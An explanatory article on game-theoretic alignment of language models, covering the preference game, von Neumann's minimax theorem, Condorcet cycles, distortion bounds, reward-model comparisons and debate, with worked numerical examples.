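# Two-player games for aligning language models: preference games and debate

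## Responses as moves and preferences as payoffs

Two-player games for aligning language models are training methods in which two models compete for payoffs set by people's judgements or by predictions of those judgements. Alignment here means making a model behave as people intend. In the preference game, two models each write a response to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and each model's payoff is its probability of winning. Both games rely on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

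### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to align a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has only one player. It starts from comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a typical one: the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, one response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. A human labeller marks the first as better. From many such pairs, developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

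P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y to y'. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high scores. Researchers call the model a policy and write it π, because for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over responses. The objective is

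maximise (average of r(x, y)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before this stage, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it (zero if the two agree). The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses unlike any that the labellers compared, where the scores are least reliable. The optimal policy has a closed form, with π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). As τ shrinks towards zero, this policy concentrates all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

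### The preference game

The preference game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference model in place of a reward model's scores. A preference model is a function that takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and returns P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that y is preferred to y'. It can be a classifier trained on the same comparisons as a reward model, or an existing language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. Because it takes both responses as input, it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward model can do that, since r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cycles are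 common when many responses are compared.

The players are two policies, π and π'. Each draws a response without seeing the other's. In game theory a pure strategy is a definite move, here one particular response, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. A language model that samples its answers is therefore playing a mixed strategy already. The first player's payoff is its win rate,

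P(π ≻ π') = the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts x, responses y from π and responses y' from π',

and the second player's payoff is P(π' ≻ π).

Munos and colleagues assume that the preference model is antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1. If 60% of people prefer A to B, then 40% prefer B to A, with any ties split evenly. Averaging preserves this property, so the two players' win rates also add up to 1 whatever the players do. The preference game is therefore a constant-sum game, in which a player can gain only what the other loses. Subtracting 1/2 from both payoffs makes it a zero-sum game and leaves the best moves the same, since subtracting the same amount from every payoff cannot change their order. Antisymmetry also implies that a policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, which will be important below.

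### The minimax theorem and the 50% guarantee

A cautious player who doesn't know what the opponent will do picks the policy π whose lowest win rate against any opponent policy π' is highest. That win rate is max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π'), which the first player can secure when it announces its policy and the opponent then replies. If the opponent has to announce first, the first player can secure min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π'). This second value is at least as high as the first, because replying is never worse than announcing.

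Von Neumann's minimax theorem makes them equal. In any two-player constant-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, provided that both players may randomise,

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π').

The common number is the value of the game. The finiteness condition holds here because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has a finite, though enormous, number of possible responses.

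The 50% guarantee follows from the theorem. Let v be the left side. On the right side, we can use antisymmetry to replace P(π ≻ π') with 1 − P(π' ≻ π). Subtracting from 1 swaps maximum and minimum, so the right side becomes 1 − max over π' of min over π of P(π' ≻ π). The subtracted term is v with the players' names swapped. Since the theorem makes the two sides equal, v = 1 − v, and so v = 1/2.

So there is a policy π* whose worst-case win rate is 1/2, meaning that it wins at least half the time on average against any policy. If both players use π*, each earns 1/2. A player who switches to another policy π earns P(π ≻ π*) = 1 − P(π* ≻ π), which is at most 1/2. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair (π*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium, and it is symmetric because both players use the same policy. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) named such a policy a von Neumann winner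 in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*.

The guarantee is only an average over prompts and people, so a policy can win half of all comparisons while some group of people dislikes most of what it writes. It also applies only to comparisons judged by the preference model P. If P mispredicts people's preferences, another policy may beat π* when people are the judges. Finally, the theorem allows the policy to be any distribution over responses, but a network of a given size can represent only some of them.

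### A worked example

For example, one prompt might have three responses, A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.9, and C beats A with probability 0.7. Each row below shows a response's payoff against each possible opponent.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A policy that always gives the same response is easy to beat, because C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, so any equilibrium has to mix responses. Suppose an equilibrium policy plays A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, all above zero. Then each response must earn exactly 1/2 against this mixture. None can earn more, or the opponent would switch to it. None can earn less either, because the mixture earns 1/2 against itself, which is the weighted average of what the three responses earn.

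The equations are simplest in terms of margins above or below one half. A leads B by 0.1, B leads C by 0.4, and C leads A by 0.2.

- For A to break even, 0.1b = 0.2c, so b = 2c.
- For B to break even, 0.1a = 0.4c, so a = 4c.
- For C to break even, 0.2a = 0.4b, which the first two already imply.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 7c = 1, and the equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. It is easy to check against the table:

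- A earns (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2.
- B earns (4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2.
- C earns (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2.

Any mixture of the three responses gets a weighted average of these numbers, which is also 1/2. The equilibrium does better against a weaker opponent. For example, if we add a fourth response D that loses to each of the others with probability 0.8, the 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 mixture is still the equilibrium, but it wins 80% of the time against a policy that always answers D.

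B is the strongest response against an opponent that picks uniformly at random, with an average of 0.6, yet the equilibrium plays A twice as often as B. This is because B beats C by a wide margin. Only A beats B, and only by 0.1, so the equilibrium must include four parts of A for each part of C to cancel what B would gain against C.

These three probabilities could not come from a population in which every person ranks the three responses consistently. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities would add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.2. A learned preference model can still output them, and the theorem requires only antisymmetry.

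### Dominance, commitment and distance from equilibrium

A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. The A, B, C game has none, since the best reply to A is C, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to C is B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is always dominant. It has the largest lead, or the smallest deficit, against every possible opponent, so it earns the most in every column of the table.

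An equilibrium strategy need not be dominant, even if it always gives the same response. If we change the example so that A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, while B still beats C with probability 0.9, always answering A is the equilibrium because no response beats A more than half the time. But it is not dominant, because against an opponent that answers C, B would earn 0.9 and A only 0.6. Equilibrium play gives the best guaranteed payoff against the worst-case opponent, but another strategy can earn more against a weak one.

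In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move first, and a follower replies knowing that move. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower gives its best reply, and the leader chooses with that reply in mind. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) applies this to language models by letting the follower read the leader's actual response before writing its own. In the original A, B, C game, if the leader answers A, the follower replies C and the leader earns 0.3. If the leader answers B, the follower replies A and the leader earns 0.4. If the leader answers C, the follower replies B and the leader earns 0.1. The leader therefore picks B, and the follower earns 0.6.

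Whether randomising helps the leader depends on what the follower sees. In the textbook version, the follower knows the probabilities in the leader's policy but not which response was drawn, so the leader can commit to 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 and guarantee itself 1/2, by the minimax theorem. If the follower can read the response before choosing its own, randomising no longer helps the leader.

Training never lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off a policy is. They usually use the duality gap, which *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), writes as the highest payoff any opponent can get against π minus the lowest payoff an opponent can hold π to. The uniform policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. Its most damaging opponent always answers B and wins 0.6, leaving the uniform policy with 0.4, so the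 gap is 0.2. The policy that always answers C has a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A policy has a gap of 0 if and only if it is an equilibrium policy. The most damaging opponent is easy to find in a table of three responses, but finding it for a real language model means searching over every policy that might exploit the model.

Most practical versions of the game bring back the KL penalty. Each player's payoff is reduced by τ times its own divergence from the reference policy, and Munos and colleagues add the same amount to the opponent's payoff so that the two payoffs still sum to 1. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium, whereas the unpenalised game can have several, for instance if two responses are interchangeable. However, the penalty weakens the guarantee. The equilibrium policy's penalised payoff is at least 1/2 against any policy, but its plain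 win rate can fall below 1/2 against a policy that diverges further from the reference. The shortfall is at most τ times the difference between the two divergences.

### Debate as the second game

The preference game assumes that a person can tell which of two responses is better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed their game for questions where that assumption fails. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point alone. Irving and colleagues hope that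 lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy is to tell the truth, but they treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Exactly one debater wins, so the game is constant-sum and the minimax theorem applies. The symmetry argument does not automatically carry over, because one debater speaks first, and if the order of speaking confers an advantage, the value of the game can differ from 1/2.

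### Where the two games came from

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of choosing by a lottery that no alternative can beat to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. That work belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, where such a lottery is called a minimax winner.

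It entered machine learning through search engines. A user's clicks are poor evidence of how good a ranking is in absolute terms, but decent evidence of which of two rankings is better. In 2009, Yisong Yue and others turned this into the dueling bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most early work assumed that one action beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption and took the von Neumann winner as the goal, since one always exists. They also noted that adding copies of an action doesn't affect a von Neumann winner's guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold against each opponent separately. Adding copies can, however, change which action wins the most pairwise contests, so a rule that chooses that action can be swayed by duplicates.

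Debate has different origins. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, drew on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, and on complexity theory, where a weak referee can settle very hard questions by watching two strong players.

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the preference game to language models in a paper first circulated in 2023. Two groups then independently recast it as self-play, in which a model trains against itself or its own earlier versions. Swamy and colleagues proved that a second player is unnecessary. If two copies start out identical and learn by the same rule, they receive the same feedback at every step because of antisymmetry, so they stay identical and only one needs to be trained. They tested the idea on simulated control tasks. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues,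 2024) introduced a version for fine-tuning language models. In each round, the model trains on responses written by the previous round's model and compared by a preference model.

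## What the equilibrium policy does with conflicting preferences

The equilibrium of the A, B, C game mixes three responses because the game has no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. When a preference game does have one, the equilibrium always gives that response. Most of the results below are for the game without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy always mixes a little, because it keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce.

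### One answer or several

Suppose that y* is a Condorcet winner and the opponent always answers y*. A policy that sometimes answers something else wins half the time when it answers y* and less than half the time when it doesn't, so its overall win rate is below 1/2. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, so it must always answer y*. A response that wins every comparison by only 51 to 49 therefore gets all the probability, just as one that wins by 99 to 1 would.

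Suppose instead that an equilibrium policy always gives some response y. No other response can beat y more than half the time, or the opponent would switch to it. Liu and colleagues assume that no two responses tie exactly, so y must beat all the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, then, the policy has to mix responses, and it has to mix at least three. With only two, one would beat the other and so win more than half the time against the mixture, which no response can do at equilibrium.

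A cycle in the preferences doesn't always make the equilibrium policy mix responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which the first three form a cycle but the fourth beats them with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. In another of their examples, every majority is two thirds. Three responses form a cycle, and a fourth beats the first but loses to the other two. The equilibrium policy gives each of the first three a third of the time and never gives the fourth, which would beat that mixture with probability only (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9.

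Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it doesn't always do so. When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy puts all its probability on that response, so a minority that dislikes it gets nothing, even if the minority makes up 49% of the population.

### What a reward model chooses instead

Suppose we train a reward model on the A, B, C game, with labellers comparing every pair equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had, so the scores rank the responses by total wins. B has 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, A has 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and C has 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A policy that maximises the score always answers B, although people prefer A to B by 60 to 40. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 63% of the time (the true figure is 40%) and that A beats C 53% of the time (the true figure is 30%). No ranking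 can agree with all three majorities in a cycle, but the fitted ranking B, A, C agrees with only one, while A, B, C would agree with two.

The reward model and the equilibrium can also disagree when preferences contain no cycle. If, in the example, A instead beats both B and C with probability 0.6, A is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always outputs A. The reward model still ranks B first, because B's win probabilities against the other two responses sum to 1.3 and A's sum to 1.2.

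A developer might prefer B because it has the highest average win rate against the other responses. However, that average depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If labellers almost never compared B with C, the fit would rest on the other two pairs and rank C above A and A above B, moving B from first place to last. Munos and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses in its training data, but a preference model essentially doesn't, because it estimates each pair directly. With enough data on every pair, the equilibrium stays the same however often each pair appears.

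### A small shift in the population

Munos and colleagues also show how differently the two methods can react when the annotator population changes. They imagine three types of annotator, each with a preference about only one pair of responses. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. If the types are equally common, every response has the same total wins, and the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. The table shows what happens when type 1's share of the population falls or rises by one percentage point.

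| Shares of types 1, 2 and 3 | Highest reward | Equilibrium probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3%, 33.8%, 33.8% | y₁ | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| 34.3%, 32.8%, 32.8% | y₂ | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

A policy that maximises the reward switches from always answering y₁ to always answering y₂, while no equilibrium probability moves by more than two percentage points. The equilibrium probabilities change so little because, in any cycle of three responses, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a slight change in the margins changes the probabilities only slightly. In the A, B, C game, these margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

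The equilibrium policy isn't always more stable than the reward-maximising one, though. A KL penalty would smooth out the reward-maximising policy as well, so that a tiny difference in scores made only a small difference to its probabilities. The equilibrium can also jump when a majority changes sides. If A's lead over B in the A, B, C game shrinks to almost nothing, the equilibrium approaches two thirds A and one third B. If B then takes a tiny lead, it becomes a Condorcet winner and the policy answers B every time.

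### Why cycles rule out a reward model

Even without the Bradley-Terry assumption, a reward model can't match the majority preferences in the A, B, C game. Liu and colleagues require only that if a majority prefers y to y', then y has the higher score. They prove that, barring ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. As explained earlier, a cycle rules such scores out. Without a cycle, we can order the responses so that each one beats all those after it, and assign decreasing scores in that order.

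We only need to look for cycles of three. In a longer cycle where y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃, either y₃ beats y₁, which completes a cycle of three, or y₁ beats y₃, so we can leave out y₂ and get a shorter cycle.

To find out how likely cycles are, Liu and colleagues consider three or more labellers, each with a strict ranking of all n responses. The rankings can be uniformly random or, more generally, follow a Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeller then fills in a ranking from the top, picking each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero more slowly, roughly like 1/√n with three labellers. It still falls to zero if a sizeable minority of the labellers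 have arbitrary rankings. If these assumptions hold, reward models will usually misrepresent majority preferences, and equilibrium policies will usually mix.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Fixed bounds on the weights mean that as the number of responses grows, so does the number that are nearly as good as the best one. This is plausible for versions of a poem, but much less so for answers to an arithmetic question.

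The number of labellers matters even more. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person ranks a response with weight λ₁ above one with weight λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). This is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score. So if the weights are all different, the population has no cycles, and its Condorcet winner is the response with the largest weight. The cycles in the theorem come from polling a fixed number of labellers. For example, if two thirds of the population prefer one response to another, a majority of three randomly chosen labellers will prefer the other response about 26% of the time. With thousands of responses, some of these reversals are almost certain to form a cycle. The theorem therefore describes the majorities of a small panel and is not evidence about whether a large population has cycles, because the Luce model with unequal weights already rules them out.

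Liu and colleagues caution that they study the case of many responses and training that runs to the optimum. In practice, labellers rank only a few responses and developers stop training early, so models trained on rewards collapse only partly onto one answer.

### How often cycles occur

With three responses, six rankings are possible. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the population holding each ranking at random and found that majority preferences formed a cycle in about 6% of cases. Real populations aren't random draws, so this is only a rough guide. They also cite a documented cycle in a large electorate, which shows that cycles occur in real populations, though one example can't show how often.

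Cycles appear readily when preferences depend on several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which of two language models was better. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. Such a cycle was easy to find because the search covered every set of three measures and many models, and the votes came from measures rather than people. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately built cycles from a dataset that rates responses for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, using a different quality to decide each comparison. The four resulting datasets, with 216 to 363 cyclic examples each, are useful for testing whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but the number of examples depends on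 how the datasets were built.

Language models that act as judges can also be inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time, and found non-transitive judgements both when the models were close in quality and when they were far apart. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the problem as significant even for GPT-4, and notes that an earlier attempt to fix it with six prompts helped only a little. Developers often use a language model as the preference model in the preference game. If its choices form a cycle and no response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy mixes responses even if people have a clear favourite.

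A judge's choices can form cycles without being incoherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings, with different orderings applying on different occasions. The same mechanism produces Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

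What matters most for the preference game is how often human majorities form a cycle over responses to the same prompt, and none of these figures measures that. Measuring it would take many people comparing every pair from the same small set of responses. But the equilibrium and the reward model can disagree even if cycles turn out to be rare, as the version of the example with A as Condorcet winner shows.

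### The same rule in voting theory

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment as an election in which the responses are the candidates. The equilibrium of the preference game is then what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, which Kreweras and Fishburn studied. It is a probability distribution over candidates whose average margin against any other distribution is at least zero, where the margin between two candidates is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. The preference game's payoffs are these margins, shifted and rescaled, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

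Training on a reward model corresponds to a different voting rule, the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always picks it. But red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model favours red.

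Red wins only because green is an option, although everyone prefers red to green. Blue would beat red by 3 points to 2 without green, but adding green gives red five more points and blue only three, so red wins 7 to 6. The maximal lottery always picks blue, with or without green. In general, deleting a response that the lottery never picks doesn't change the lottery. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt showing that suitable versions of these conditions can hold together if the outcome may be a lottery, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies them.

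### Random answers to factual questions

The equilibrium policy may not randomise at all on a factual question, where a random answer would seem like a defect. If a majority prefers the correct answer to each wrong one, the correct answer is a Condorcet winner and the policy always gives it. If many correct responses differ in wording and a majority prefers each of them to each incorrect response, the policy gives only correct responses, and any randomness affects only the wording.

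This reply depends on people recognising the right answer. If most of them prefer a confident falsehood to every other answer, the equilibrium policy always gives it. A reward model trained on the same comparisons will generally have the same problem.

### Average utility and strength of preference

Majority comparisons count a mild preference as much as a strong one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much this can lower average utility. In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably users choose the response with higher utility. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy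 could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst possible population, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

For the equilibrium policy, the distortion is

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 if β is 1 and 2.53 if β is 5, and it approaches β/2 for large β. The upper bound follows from the 50% guarantee:

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
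2. The curve σ is not a straight line, but straight lines bound it. For utilities between 0 and 1, the probability of preferring x to y exceeds 1/2 by at most β(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Here 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β.
3. Take x from the equilibrium policy and y from the best policy, and average over users and responses. By step 1, the average excess is at least zero, so a quarter of the equilibrium policy's utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's utility. The ratio of the two is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

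Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison. Their argument uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, 20% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, and the remaining 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The average utility is 0.2 for a and 0.08 for every other response. Yet a beats each of the others almost exactly half the time, because the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out. With small adjustments, every comparison is an even split. Nothing in the data then distinguishes a from the other responses, so if there are many responses, any method is unlikely to find it.

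So ignoring intensity has a real drawback, and changing the voting rule won't remove it. Asking each user for more comparisons could help in principle, since a method could then use patterns in one person's answers. But the same lower bound applies to every rule that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others, including the equilibrium and the Borda count. A developer who cares about intensity needs other information, such as ratings.

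Reward-based training does worse in this framework. Without a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the equilibrium's distortion, and at most D(β)². With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the example that proves this, almost all comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy hardly ever gives. The limit stops the trained policy from giving c much more often, so it has to choose between the other two responses, a and b. The reward model has scored these mainly by how they did against c, and it gives the higher score to the one with far lower average utility. The equilibrium avoids this because it is defined by comparisons only between policies that satisfy the limit. The example needs a large mismatch between the training comparisons and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues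 leave open how bad reward-based training can be without one.

All these bounds assume that every user gets the same policy. If half of the users value only the first of two responses and the other half value only the second, any single policy has an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that knows each user's type can reach 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. Given enough comparisons, no fixed mixture of responses can beat the policy by much within any group, and the distortion bound D(β) holds for each group separately. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure utility.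 The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary equilibrium policy. This suggests that some of the loss comes from treating everyone alike, although the test had only four options and a language model can write a far wider range of responses.

### A Markov chain instead of an equilibrium

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question whether the worst-case opponent is the right standard and call the equilibrium objective pessimistic. Their alternative starts with a response x from the reference policy and draws a new response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is large if people tend to prefer y to x. It then replaces x with y and repeats, which forms a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Koriyama and Liang prove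 that the distribution of responses converges at a geometric rate to a single stationary distribution, which they take as the aligned policy.

In the A, B, C game with a uniform reference policy and U(x, y) set to the log-odds that y beats x, the chain settles at 34% A, 42% B and 24% C, whereas the equilibrium without a penalty is 57% A, 29% B and 14% C. Most of this difference comes from the reference policy. If the players use the same U as their payoff, with a KL penalty at τ = 1, the equilibrium is 37% A, 45% B and 18% C, which is close to the chain's result. Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain and this penalized equilibrium agree to first order whenever U is close to a difference of scores, so the choice between them matters mainly when preferences are strongly cyclic.

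The chain can also improve on a response that a user has already seen. Koriyama and Liang consider three annotators whose rankings form a cycle, and suppose that one of them keeps asking until she gets her favourite response. The equilibrium policy draws each of the three responses with equal probability, so she needs three samples on average. If the chain always moves to the response that most people prefer to the current one, she needs two on average. But drawing at random without repeating a rejected response would also take two on average, so this example doesn't show a benefit from the preference information.

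## What the constant-sum assumption secures

The 50% guarantee depends on the preference game having a constant sum and being symmetric (the players could swap roles without changing the game). The minimax theorem requires only the constant sum, and symmetry then fixes the game's value at 1/2.

Neither property implies the other. Debate has a constant sum but may not be symmetric. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects can confess or stay silent, is symmetric but does not have a constant sum, because both suspects do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

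### Where the two properties come from

Let u₁(π, π') and u₂(π, π') be the players' payoffs when the first uses policy π and the second uses π'. For all π and π', the two properties require:

- Constant sum: u₁(π, π') + u₂(π, π') is always the same number.
- Symmetry: u₂(π, π') = u₁(π', π).

If each player's payoff is its own win rate, the game is symmetric whatever the preference model outputs, but it is constant-sum only if the preference model is antisymmetric. If the second player's payoff is instead 1 minus the first player's win rate, the game is constant-sum by definition, but it is symmetric only under the same condition. When the preference model is antisymmetric, the two definitions give the same game, which is both symmetric and constant-sum.

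The KL penalty preserves both properties if its strength τ is the same for both players and each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff. If τ differs between the players, the payoffs still sum to 1, but the player with the smaller τ has an advantage. If each player is penalized only for its own divergence, the sum varies but the equilibria stay the same. The opponent's penalty depends only on the opponent's policy, so removing it from a player's payoff can't change that player's best reply.

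### What follows from a constant sum and symmetry

In a constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff. Suppose (p, q) and (p', q') are both equilibria, and let u be the first player's payoff.

1. Since p is a best reply to q, u(p, q) ≥ u(p', q).
2. Since q' is a best reply to p', it holds p' to the lowest possible payoff, so u(p', q) ≥ u(p', q').
3. Together these give u(p, q) ≥ u(p', q'). The same argument with the equilibria exchanged gives the reverse, so all these payoffs are equal.

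If (p, q) and (p', q') are both equilibria, then (p', q) is one too, because p' earns as much against q as p does, and q holds p' to the same payoff as q' does. The equilibria are therefore interchangeable, so two developers who each find an equilibrium policy don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

Because the game is symmetric, if (p, q) is an equilibrium, so is (q, p). By interchangeability, (p, p) is also an equilibrium, so a single model can play both sides. In the game with a KL penalty, where the equilibrium is unique, the two players' policies must be the same, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes.

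The two properties also make it possible to find the equilibrium by repeated play. A learner's regret R after T rounds is how much more it would have won in total by using the best single policy throughout. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret R/T falls to zero. Swamy and colleagues prove that when such an algorithm plays against its own current policy, the average of its policies approaches equilibrium. The reasoning is short:

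1. The learner wins half the time against a copy of itself, so it wins T/2 in total.
2. By the definition of regret, no fixed policy would have won more than T/2 + R against the same opponents. Every policy therefore wins at most 1/2 + R/T against the learner's average policy, which picks one of the T rounds at random and answers as the learner did in that round.
3. By antisymmetry, the average policy wins at least 1/2 − R/T against every policy. Its duality gap is at most 2R/T.

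This guarantee covers only the average policy. The latest one can keep circling the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

### Games without a constant sum

Changing the payoff for ties is enough to make the game no longer constant-sum. Suppose that people prefer X to Y with probability 0.6, and that the judge declares a tie when both players give the same response. If each player gets 1/2 for a tie, both always answer X. If each gets 0, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

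| | Second player answers X | Second player answers Y |
|---|---|---|
| First player answers X | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| First player answers Y | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

This game is still symmetric, but it has three equilibria with different payoffs. In one, the first player answers X and earns 0.6 while the second answers Y and earns 0.4. Another has the roles reversed. In the third, both players answer X 60% of the time and earn 0.24 each.

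These equilibria aren't interchangeable. If each player chooses the equilibrium that favours it, both answer X and earn nothing. Equilibrium play also doesn't protect a player from a hostile opponent. The 60% mixture earns 0.24 at equilibrium but only 0.16 against an opponent that always answers X. Answering X 40% of the time gives the best guarantee, 0.24 against any opponent. The players can also both gain by agreeing to give different answers, whereas debaters in a constant-sum game have no joint gain from colluding.

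Equilibria are also harder to compute in general-sum games. Even with two players, finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have solutions but for which no efficient general algorithm is known. No-regret learning doesn't solve this, since in general it leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the players' moves can be correlated.

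A constant-sum game, by contrast, can be solved with a linear program that finds the response probabilities with the highest guaranteed chance of winning against every response. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses this to choose answers without further training. Its method draws N responses from the reference policy, compares them in pairs, and solves the resulting game for a distribution over them. If the preference model is antisymmetric, each pair needs only one query, because the result also determines the reverse comparison.

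Giving up the constant sum doesn't always have these consequences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, gives an attacker and a defender separate objectives and still proves that the equilibrium is unique.

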